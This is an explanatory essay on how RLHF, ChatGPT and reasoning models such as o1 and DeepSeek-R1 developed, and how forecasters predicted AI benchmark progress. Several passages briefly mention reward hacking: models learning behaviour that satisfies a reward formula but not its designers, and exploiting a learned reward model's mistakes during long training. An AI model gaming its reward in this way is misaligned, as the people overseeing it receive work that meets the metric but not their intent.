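All this was for one narrow task, but in December 2021 Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI researchers, proposed a much broader use. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wanted an assistant that would help with any task involving text and be "helpful, honest, and harmless". They got a passable one without reinforcement learning by placing 14 invented conversations before the user's request. With models of up to 52 billion weights, they also found that learning from ranked preferences worked much better than imitation when answers varied in quality by degrees, but made little difference when answers were simply right or wrong, such as code that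 passes or fails its tests. The paper includes a picture of the interface, where a person types a request and chooses between two replies. Someone who saw it could have described ChatGPT fairly well eleven months before its release, although the researchers presented their assistant as a way to study safety.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI completed the sequence in March 2022 with InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote answers to some 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's answers to another 33,000 or so. Each ranking covered four to nine answers and so gave up to 36 pairwise comparisons. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers.

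The labellers preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion, even when GPT-3 got a carefully chosen prompt with examples. When the two models were the same size, the labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 had the better prompt. InstructGPT also made up information about half as often in tasks such as summarising (21% against 41%). The labellers were judging answers to other people's requests and agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so these figures measure the taste of a small group. But a separate set of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences.

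Standard benchmarks would have misled a forecaster about the value of this training. In its basic form, it made GPT-3 worse on several of them, and Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing in some ordinary pretraining. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of benchmark tasks with written instructions, as other research groups had done with similar models. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. The benchmarks consisted largely of tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and answering questions, which made up only about 18% of what customers asked for. More than half of the requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, which a small company with paying customers could see but a researcher who relied on published scores could not.

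### Why safety researchers developed it

AI safety was a motive for this work from the start. Christiano and colleagues wrote that a reward formula may produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the people who wrote it, and linked this to concerns about AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. Stiennon and colleagues cited "longer-term concerns about the misalignment of AI systems" as one reason for studying summaries. OpenAI's alignment team developed InstructGPT. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who led the reinforcement learning team behind ChatGPT, told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley that the 2017 paper came from the company's safety team, which wanted models "to actually listen to us". He joined the effort around the time GPT-3 finished training.

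The basic idea of learning from human feedback came from outside safety research, as TAMER shows. Safety researchers deserve the credit for making it work with deep networks and then with language models, which they did for a reason most other researchers did not share. Ziegler and colleagues argued in 2019 that complicated human values are easiest to express in language, so safe reinforcement learning would need to work with language. They correctly forecast the direction of the field and gave a reason for it, but did not mention a consumer product.

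In 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that, for their customers' tasks, spending on training with human feedback would currently help more than spending on larger models. The final training run for the largest InstructGPT model used less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3. Anyone who already had GPT-3 could therefore make it much more useful with little extra compute.

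### What OpenAI expected of ChatGPT

ChatGPT added little to the published method. OpenAI (2022) announced it as a "sibling model to InstructGPT", trained in the same way except that the data included conversations in which a trainer played both the user and the assistant. The underlying model had finished training early that year. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Schulman said that OpenAI had released another instruction-following model shortly before ChatGPT, and that an outsider who put a chat interface on it would have got "decently close". People outside the company therefore had most of what they technically needed to make the product or predict it.

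OpenAI's staff did not predict ChatGPT's success either. Schulman told Manke that 30 or 40 friends and relatives of staff tried the chatbot, and that they "basically liked it, but no one really raved about it". Kahn (2023) reports in *The inside story of ChatGPT* that testers did not know what to talk to it about, and that OpenAI turned for a while to building chatbots for particular professions. That effort struggled, partly because OpenAI lacked suitable data. Staff were also much more excited about GPT-4, which had finished training in August 2022. Schulman told Patel that "people forgot about chat for a little while".

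Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kahn that he had doubted whether a public release would work. According to Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023), he expected no more than "one tweet thread with 5k likes". The software developer Simon Willison (2023) quotes a report in The Atlantic that some employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Sam Altman, the chief executive, later said he had been wrong by about a factor of ten.

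Nearly all of these accounts date from after the release, and people may have exaggerated their surprise because an unexpected triumph makes a good story. But hindsight usually leads people to overstate their foresight, whereas these people recalled failing to foresee the response. Their accounts also fit how they behaved at the time, since the launch was so quiet that many employees did not know it had happened. Altman's message that day, which Willison (2025) reproduces, called ChatGPT "an early demo of what's possible" and predicted that "language interfaces are going to be a big deal". He was right about the direction but, by his own account, badly underestimated the response.

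The record of earlier public chatbots gave little reason to expect ChatGPT to be a hit. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its launch in 2016, after Twitter users got it to post racist messages. Meta's BlenderBot 3 had a lukewarm reception in August 2022, and that November Meta took down the public demo of Galactica, a model for writing about science, after about three days of complaints that it made things up. ChatGPT came out some two weeks later. Google's LaMDA and its predecessor Meena were good at conversation, but Schulman said that they were mostly suited to fun, such as playing a character, and could not have helped him reorganise his code. The InstructGPT results were a reason for more optimism, because they showed progress on the faults that had made earlier chatbots fail.

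Schulman thinks ChatGPT caught on because it was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality and fabricated slightly less, and because people showed each other what they had done with it. A test with 40 friends can measure whether people like a product, but hardly how fast its use will spread. Anyone could also sign up for ChatGPT for free, whereas OpenAI's customers had to get through a waiting list for most of the InstructGPT project.

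### Who paid, and when

Very little of this history would have appeared in a list of large grants. Christiano and colleagues estimated that training a program on one Atari game cost about $25 in computing and, at the American minimum wage, $36 in human labour. Most of the cost of the language experiments came from the pretrained models they used, which the companies had trained anyway.

OpenAI and DeepMind funded the work from their own budgets. Google owned DeepMind, and OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory because its founders feared that Google would otherwise monopolise a very powerful technology. According to Kahn, Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Reid Hoffman and other donors pledged $1 billion, but tax records show that the nonprofit received only a fraction of it. The donors were funding a rival to Google that was committed to openness. The method did not exist yet, so their support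 was not evidence that human feedback would work.

Microsoft invested in OpenAI for commercial reasons. Its chief executive worried that the company was behind in AI, and OpenAI needed the large cluster of chips that Microsoft was building for language models. After investing $1 billion in 2019, Microsoft put in another $2 billion, which neither company disclosed and Fortune revealed only in January 2023. Outsiders therefore missed a useful signal, though OpenAI's finances would have looked discouraging in any case. Documents that Kahn saw projected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022 and spending of about $545 million, more than three quarters of it on computing and data.

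In January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release, Microsoft announced that it would invest up to $10 billion more in OpenAI. Venture capital firms were competing to buy OpenAI employees' shares at a reported valuation of $29 billion. OpenAI was already raising money when it released ChatGPT (it called the timing a coincidence), so some investors must have been interested beforehand. But the publicly reported rush to invest came after everyone could try the product, much as Google bought Hinton's company only after AlexNet won.

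### Forecasts before and after the release

AI Impacts repeated its survey of AI researchers in mid-2022 and again in autumn 2023. ChatGPT was released between the two, so comparing them gives a rough natural experiment on its effect. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the second of these surveys, which had 2,778 respondents. It defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a stricter definition than Müller and Bostrom's. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The survey team fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

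| Forecast | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines could do every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |

The forecast date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier in a single year. Over the previous six years, it had moved only one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060.

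A change in who answered could explain some of this. The 2022 survey covered authors from two conferences, and the 2023 survey covered six publication venues, but Grace and colleagues found that the additional venues made no notable difference. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest, so a larger share of them would have brought the date forward. Even a change from none of the respondents to all of them would move it by only about 11 years, which is less than the whole change. People who had recently become more impressed by AI may also have been keener to fill in the survey, and this is harder to rule out.

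The wording of the questions changed the forecasts even more than the year between surveys did. Half of the respondents gave the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and they forecast a 50% chance within 17 years. The other half gave probabilities for fixed years, and they forecast a 50% chance within 34 years. Both surveys used both versions, however, and even 34 years was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. The gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations was about 70 years, nearly as wide as in 2016.

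Researchers changed their minds much less about particular abilities. Forecasts moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks in both surveys and later for the other 11, with an average shift of one year. This is partly because a forecast of six years cannot fall by 13. But the contrast also suggests that many respondents had become more optimistic about AI in general without a clear idea of what it would do sooner.

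The change in opinion was probably real, but we can't tell from the surveys how much of it was due to ChatGPT. GPT-4, Bard and Claude also came out in 2023, and two widely publicised open letters warned about AI's dangers. GPT-4 provided much more new evidence than ChatGPT about what larger models could do. By the time of the 2022 survey, researchers could already have read about GPT-3, the scaling laws and InstructGPT, yet the forecast had hardly moved. To the extent that ChatGPT changed their minds, they were responding to a method that had been public for months but that they could now try for themselves.

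## Models that reason before they answer

The first version of ChatGPT began its answer straight away, whether the question was easy or hard. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that writes out its working before it answers, sometimes at great length. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports results on the 2024 AIME, an American contest for strong high-school mathematicians. GPT-4o, the company's main chat model at the time, solved 12% of the problems, while the full version of o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each.

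Two graphs in the announcement showed accuracy on the AIME rising steadily, one as OpenAI used more compute for reinforcement learning and the other as the finished model used more compute on each problem. The compute axes are logarithmic, so each further gain takes several times as much compute as the last. Even so, developers now had a second way to improve answers by adding compute, besides training a bigger model.

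OpenAI revealed little about the training itself. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a working recipe in January 2025.

### A reward for the right answer

RLHF needs a reward model because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. Mathematics problems don't need a reward model, because a program can compare the final answer with the known one. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used this kind of check to train a model called R1-Zero. They started with a pretrained model of 671 billion weights and showed it no human examples of reasoning, only telling it to write its working between one pair of markers and its answer between another.

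The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for using the markers properly. For programming problems, the correctness part came from running the code on a set of tests. The reward did not depend on whether the reasoning was sensible. The researchers avoided a learned reward model here because they had found that long training teaches a model to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

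R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question, and the training algorithm compared each attempt with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$. Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0 (leaving out the reward for format). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so $A_i$ is about 1.7 for each right attempt and −0.6 for each wrong one. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every $A_i$ is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question. Training ran for 10,400 steps with 32 questions each, for a total of more than five million attempts.

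During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. (The 77.9% comes from a revised version of the paper; the January 2025 version gave 71.0%.) Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7%. The model's working also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although nothing in the reward favoured length. R1-Zero began to check its results, go back and try other approaches, and at one point it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often. When the researchers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, about as long as a short novel, both accuracy and length jumped.

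The training built on what the model had already learned in pretraining. Guo and colleagues note that the pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero was an awkward assistant that mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. On AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow general instructions, it won only 24.7% of comparisons with a reference model. DeepSeek's finished product, R1, won 87.6% after further training on written examples and on preferences like those used in RLHF. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, barely more than R1-Zero, so rewarding right answers had produced nearly all of the mathematical gain.

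### Many attempts and one answer

Another way to spend more compute on a problem is to try it many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a $p = 5\%$ chance of being correct, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one correct answer, and a hundred give 99.4%. But to use the answer, someone has to know which attempt is correct. Picking one of the hundred at random still gives a 5% chance of being right.

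The right answer is easier to pick out for some problems than for others. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, contrasts solving a Sudoku with naming the capital of Bhutan. A Sudoku is hard to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid. Someone who doesn't know Bhutan's capital can't recognise the right answer, and thinking for two years would not help.

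Where no perfect check exists, the simplest method is voting, which picks the most common answer among the model's attempts. It works if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If 5% of attempts are right and 20% make the same mistake, adding more attempts makes that mistake more likely to win. *RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of Google's Minerva model. Voting raised its score on the MATH set of competition problems from 33.6% to 50.3%, but the gains stopped before 100 attempts.

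A trained checker can do better, but its errors matter more as problems get harder. If a checker accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones, then with $p = 5\%$ an accepted answer is right with probability $0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.02)$, or 72%. With $p = 0.1\%$, that probability falls to 5%. More attempts do not change these figures, because right answers and false acceptances increase in the same proportion.

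OpenAI's results from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, show how much selection improved a model's score. The company entered a version of o1 with extra training in programming, which wrote many programs for each problem but could submit only 50. It scored 213 points using OpenAI's selection method, compared with the average of 156 it would have scored with random choices. When OpenAI let it submit 10,000 programs per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal, without the selection method, because the contest's own grader then picked out the best programs.

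The formula also helps explain why the shift did not come sooner. R1-Zero could learn from a question only if at least one of its 16 attempts succeeded. When $p$ is 5%, that happens for 56% of questions, but when $p$ is 0.1%, it happens for fewer than 2%. A much weaker model would have learned nothing from nearly all of its questions. Brown says in another interview, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, that the same approach on top of GPT-2 would have achieved almost nothing.

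### Search in Go, poker and Hex

Game-playing programs had long played better when they used more computation during a game. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go player in 2016, took about 30 seconds per move. According to Brown, it was noticeably worse than the best humans if it had to move immediately.

Brown learned the same lesson from poker. Research groups had competed for years by training larger and larger models of the game. In 2015, a program from his group at Carnegie Mellon University played 80,000 hands against four professionals and lost by 9.1 big blinds (a compulsory bet) per hundred hands. Its successor, which also searched for good moves during play, beat professionals in 2017. Brown told Latent Space that, in the games he had worked on, letting a program think before acting improved its play as much as making the model 1,000 to 100,000 times bigger.

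These methods were hard to apply to other tasks. AlphaGo's form of search does not work for poker, let alone for a question in plain English. A forecaster in 2017 could have concluded that search would be very valuable in language models if anyone found a general form of it, but had no way to tell from the games when that might happen.

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how much search it takes to replace training. Jones trained about 200 models to play Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board, and varied how many positions each model could examine before a move. Ten times as much training replaced about 15 times as much search at the same playing strength. At that rate, making up for a hundredfold cut in training would take about 225 times as much search. Jones had expected computation during play to be worth much less than computation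 during training, and was surprised by how evenly one could replace the other.

The result was a by-product of a project on something else. Jones credited the idea to Jared Kaplan, who had led the work on scaling laws for language models, and thanked Jan Leike, Paul Christiano and others in the same circle for advice. So some people close to the leading laboratories were thinking about this trade-off by April 2021. However, Hex is a simple game with a clear winner, and Jones did not claim that the rate would hold elsewhere.

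### From word problems to written reasoning

In October 2021, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI applied repeated sampling to language models in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They collected 8,500 school maths problems, called GSM8K, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 on them. They also trained a second model, the verifier, to estimate whether a solution was right, labelling its training examples by the final answer alone. Choosing the solution the verifier rated highest among 100 attempts helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. With more than 400 attempts the score fell, apparently because the search turned up wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly.

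The same paper estimated that if the trend for fine-tuning continued, a model would need $10^{16}$ weights, or about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80% of the problems. Cobbe and colleagues offered this extrapolation as a reason to look for better methods, and they were right. As a forecast, it would have been badly wrong within three years. In September 2024, OpenAI wrote that leading models did so well on GSM8K that it no longer distinguished them.

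They also found that a model with 6 billion weights solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote out its steps and 5.2% when it gave only the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, January 2022) reported a similar benefit without further training, from putting eight worked examples in the prompt. In one test problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

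The gain appeared only in models with around 100 billion weights or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than without them. Wei and colleagues also had a model write a row of dots instead of the steps, which added tokens but no reasoning. This did not help, so the content of the steps mattered, not just the extra computation.

The closest forerunner of R1-Zero came two months later. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a 6-billion-weight model write out reasoning for thousands of questions, kept the reasoning that led to right answers, fine-tuned the original model on it and repeated the process. The resulting model scored 72.5% on a test of common sense, against 73.0% for a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. The paper also describes the goal as a reinforcement learning problem, with a reward of 1 when the final answer is right and 0 when it is wrong.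 DeepSeek used the same reward almost three years later, with added points for format.

Zelikman and colleagues also faced the problem that a model learns nothing from questions it never gets right. For those questions, they gave the model the right answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. DeepSeek started with a far stronger model and did not need hints.

In May 2023, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, compared verifiers trained on final answers with verifiers trained on human judgements of each step. People labelled 800,000 steps, and the verifier trained on those labels was clearly better at choosing among solutions by a model based on GPT-4. The solutions it chose were correct for 78.2% of 500 MATH problems. R1-Zero later turned out not to need expert labels for individual steps, though a reader in 2023 could reasonably have expected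 future progress to depend on large numbers of them. The researchers said they had deliberately not trained the model itself by reinforcement learning, but called doing so "a natural next step". Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman were among them, so the remark was a fairly strong hint of what OpenAI might do next.

That July, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, published *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, a review that gave readers outside the laboratories the general argument in one place. They concluded that developers could often cut training compute by roughly a factor of ten if they used ten or more times as much compute to run the model, and that this trade could go furthest on tasks whose answers were easy to check.

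In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, released a month before o1, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested several ways for a Google model to use extra compute on MATH problems. Revising one answer repeatedly tended to work best on easier problems, while trying different approaches in parallel worked better on harder ones. By choosing the method to suit the difficulty, they matched the results of the usual method, picking the best of many attempts, with about a quarter of the compute. On problems the model could sometimes solve unaided, extra compute could let it beat a model 14 times larger that answered once. On the hardest problems, extra compute hardly helped, and more pretraining was more effective.

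Snell and colleagues described the earlier evidence as mixed. Several studies had found that language models were poor at correcting their own reasoning, and the Google model needed special fine-tuning before it could revise answers well. So the public evidence in August 2024 supported using more computation when a model answers, but it was mixed on which method was best. The candidates included voting, verifiers, step labels, tree search and repeated revision. The method that succeeded was simpler than most of these proposals, just as AlexNet had left out the pretraining that many experts thought essential.

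### A job announcement, a leak and an essay

When Brown joined OpenAI in July 2023, he wrote on Twitter that he would try to make the methods of self-play and reasoning from games "truly general", and that success might one day lead to language models 1,000 times better than GPT-4. Answers might cost 1,000 times as much, but people might pay that for a new cancer drug or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Brown described the direction and mechanism of the shift 14 months ahead, with a fair account of its cost, but he gave no date or probability, only the condition "if successful". His post was also evidence of OpenAI's plans, since the company had hired someone with this stated aim.

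The next signal was much harder to interpret. On November 22, 2023, during the dispute over Sam Altman's dismissal, Reuters published *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster, sources say*. It reported that some staff saw a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star") as a possible breakthrough towards artificial general intelligence because it could solve certain mathematical problems. Reuters could not verify this, and The Verge soon quoted a source who denied that the board had received any such warning. The problems were at grade-school level, which GPT-4 could already handle, and Reuters did not explain what was new about the method, so outsiders had good reason to discount the report.

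A second Reuters report, in July 2024, was more useful. It linked Q* to Strawberry, OpenAI's code name for what became o1, and quoted a source who compared the method to STaR. Anyone who then read the 2022 STaR paper would have found the essential reward two months before o1's release.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a long essay from June 2024, came closest to describing the whole shift in advance. He argued that chatbots could effectively use only a few hundred tokens of reasoning, equivalent to a few minutes of human thought, and that if they could use millions, they could in effect work on a problem for months. He suggested that a modest amount of reinforcement learning might teach a model to notice errors, make plans and try alternatives, because it already had most of the underlying abilities. He also used Jones's exchange rate, by which 15 times more computation at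 the time of use is worth 10 times as much training. At that rate, 10,000 times more computation at the time of use would be worth about 2,500 times as much training.

The arithmetic applies a rate from Hex to language, which is a big leap, and the essay listed this among several advances that might come by 2027. But the essay did combine the parts, and the mechanism it described resembles the one o1 and R1 turned out to use. Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI until that spring, wrote that the essay rested on public information, his own ideas and San Francisco gossip. It is impossible to tell how much the gossip contributed.

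### What the laboratories knew

People at OpenAI had better evidence, and had it earlier. Brown told Latent Space that when he discussed reasoning with Sutskever in late 2021, he thought advanced AI was still far off because nobody had a general way for language models to reason, and he expected the research to take a long time. Sutskever agreed that such a method was necessary but thought it might not be that hard. Brown did not know then that Sutskever and others at OpenAI were already working on it. He says he saw "very conclusive signs of life" around October or November 2023.

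That gave OpenAI a lead of ten or eleven months over the public. Brown recalled these dates in 2025, after the method had succeeded, but they fit the timing of the first Q* report. His account is also more believable because he admits that his own forecast was wrong.

Even inside OpenAI, people disagreed about what the results meant. Many researchers working on reasoning and reinforcement learning thought the point was to learn more from limited data, since they expected to run out of useful text before they ran out of chips. Some doubted that the gains would extend beyond a few kinds of problem, and others objected to moving scarce compute away from other projects. One researcher who had seen the results left for a rival laboratory, still convinced that OpenAI was overestimating their importance. According to Brown, that person changed their mind only after o1 came out, when colleagues at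 the rival were alarmed and rebuilt their research plans around it.

Hunter Lightman, whose step-by-step paper had been one of the main public signals, told Sequoia Capital that he did not share Brown's conviction at the start. He had doubted that a model trained to predict the next token would ever go back and correct itself. He became convinced when a new model beat all of the team's specialised mathematics systems and corrected itself in parts of its working. Brown recalled that the team had discussed at length how to build in such behaviour, then tried letting the model think for longer "at least as a baseline".

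OpenAI's advantage was mainly knowing that the method worked at scale. Most of the necessary techniques had already been published, and DeepSeek had described the algorithm behind R1-Zero in early 2024, before o1 existed. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI announced o1. The announcement probably helped other laboratories a great deal, because they all learned from it that a large investment in this approach would be worthwhile.

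### The reports of a slowdown

Two months after o1's release, several news organisations reported that AI progress was slowing. The Information's *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows* (November 2024) said that OpenAI's next large model, Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. Reuters quoted Sutskever, who had left OpenAI by then, as saying that the results of scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Bloomberg reported disappointments at Google and Anthropic as well.

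These reports may well have been right about pretraining, but they were a poor guide to AI as a whole because another way to improve models had already arrived. The Reuters article discussed o1 at length as the industry's new direction, so anyone who read it carefully had less reason for pessimism than someone who saw only the headlines. On December 20, OpenAI announced o1's successor, o3, which solved 96.7% of the 2024 AIME problems.

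There were still sensible reasons for doubt that autumn. ARC Prize, which runs a contest based on abstract visual puzzles, tested o1 soon after its release and found only modest scores, although the model had done well in mathematics and programming. If the method worked only where a program could check the answers, it might have remained a specialised tool. That doubt also weakened in December, when o3 scored 75.7% on the same type of puzzle.

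OpenAI's researchers developed the new method partly because they expected pretraining data to run short. Astral Codex Ten argues more generally that when scaling an old method stops producing results, laboratories try alternatives they already have and continue scaling with those. OpenAI had started looking for an alternative before pretraining reached that point. A forecaster who believed the reports about pretraining should therefore have raised the odds of a change of method, and by November 2024 could have seen which method it was.

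### From seconds to weeks

Since then, developers have extended the time models can usefully spend on a problem. The introduction to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* puts the increase at about a thousandfold in a year, from 0.1 minutes to 100 minutes. OpenAI's team had just reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Brown said in 2026 that o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes and the olympiad model for hours, while systems that call a model many times could work for days or weeks.

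Researchers have not yet settled how best to use test-time compute. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared the main strategies on eight open models, which generated more than 30 billion tokens in total. The best strategy depended on the model and the difficulty of the problem. But for each type of model, the best achievable result kept improving with more compute.

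Researchers also disagree about how well the method works beyond problems with checkable answers. Guo and colleagues wrote that reliable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing, and that a model trained for long on an unreliable reward will learn to exploit it. Brown answers this sort of objection by citing Deep Research, an OpenAI product that writes reports on any topic. He says it does very well even though nobody can grade a report automatically. The example shows that some skill carries over, but not how much of that skill comes from rewarding right answers rather than from other training.

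Brown sees two practical limits, cost and time. If a model works on a problem for three weeks, its developers need at least three weeks to find out whether a change improved it. Running many agents in parallel saves time but usually wastes some compute. Costs fall quickly, though, and his slides suggest an ability that takes $1 million of computation today might take $100 next year. If so, forecasters can use very expensive runs to see early what ordinary users will soon have. They had no such signal before the earlier shifts, when a better answer usually required a better model.

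## Forecasting tournaments on AI benchmarks

Well before o1, contestants in forecasting tournaments had made numerical predictions about how good AI would become at mathematics. In these tournaments, people give probabilities for future events, and the organisers score the predictions once the outcomes are known.

### How forecasters earn their scores

In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records put a 2.3% chance on an AI system reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts put it at 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The Brier score for a single yes-or-no question is $(p - o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is the outcome (1 or 0), so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The first group's forecast scores $(0.023 - 1)^2 = 0.95$, and the experts' forecast scores 0.84. A forecast of 50% would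 have scored 0.25.

One terrible score is weak evidence of bad judgement. A person who gives each of 43 unrelated events a 2.3% chance should expect about one of them to happen. If exactly one does, their average score is 0.023, which is very good.

The rule also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is $q$ but states $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

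The forecaster can't do anything about the second term, and the first is smallest when $p = q$.

The answer to a benchmark question is usually a number, so forecasters spread their probability over the possible scores. The simplest check is whether the result fell inside the range they gave a 90% probability. For a well-calibrated forecaster, that should happen nine times in ten.

### Steinhardt's contest

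In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. About 60 to 70 people predicted the best score any AI system would have achieved on each of four benchmarks by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. MATH, which Steinhardt's group had compiled, consists of competition mathematics problems. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level. The other two test whether a system can recognise actions in video and classify images altered to fool it.

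| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. On MATH, where the best score in 2021 was 6.9%, the forecasters had not expected a score of 50% until 2025. They overestimated progress only on the altered images.

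The MATH result came from Minerva, the Google model that made many attempts at each problem and gave its most common answer. Google had trained a large language model further on mathematical text and had it write out its working. Even without the voting, its score would have beaten the forecast by 21 points. Wei and colleagues published their work on written reasoning in January 2022, five months after the forecasters gave their answers, so they had little reason to expect such a large gain from it.

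Google published Minerva's score on June 30, the day of the deadline. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the previous best was still about 7%. If Google had published a day later, the 12.7% forecast for MATH would have been a mild overestimate instead of the largest miss of that round.

Low pay might explain the forecasters' error, since the prizes came to about $20 per person for each question. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record and an interest in AI, for a forecast of the MATH score in 2026. Minerva's score, reached four years before that date, was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast. Even with time to think, these specialists gave only about a one-in-four chance that AI would score higher than Minerva by 2026.

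### Researchers against professional forecasters

Later accounts differ on whether machine learning researchers or professional forecasters did worse, partly because Steinhardt's view changed. In 2022 he thought the researchers had done worse. The Hypermind forecast of over 50% on MATH by 2025 had at first seemed wildly fast to him, and he believed that most of his colleagues expected even less progress than he did. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. This was only his impression, because no researchers had registered forecasts for that round.

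For the next round, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts. The best scores in June 2023 were 69.6% on MATH, from the step-by-step work of Lightman and colleagues, and 86.4% on MMLU, from GPT-4. These scores fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his predictions, near the middle of each forecast. Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd level with himself or slightly ahead, followed by the AI experts and then the professional forecasters from the 2022 tournament, with Hypermind last.

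Researchers probably did worse than the generalists in casual conversation in 2021, but those who wrote down numbers in 2022 did better. Steinhardt suspects that much of the difference came from effort, and that people who volunteer forecasts may also be better at forecasting.

Even this comparison is weak evidence. The tournament's questions were about 2024, not 2023, so Steinhardt had to judge its predictions against Metaculus's August 2023 forecasts. The experts may also simply have learned of new results sooner. Minerva came out close to the tournament's first deadline. The professionals at first gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024, although Minerva had already scored 50.3%, and they raised their forecasts in the final round.

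A contestant commented on Steinhardt's post that they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's result months before the public did. Abstaining was right, but it kept that knowledge out of the crowd's forecast.

### The Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 tournament was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. Some were experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease. The others were superforecasters. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most superforecasters earned that title by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in a US government contest to forecast world events.

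By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
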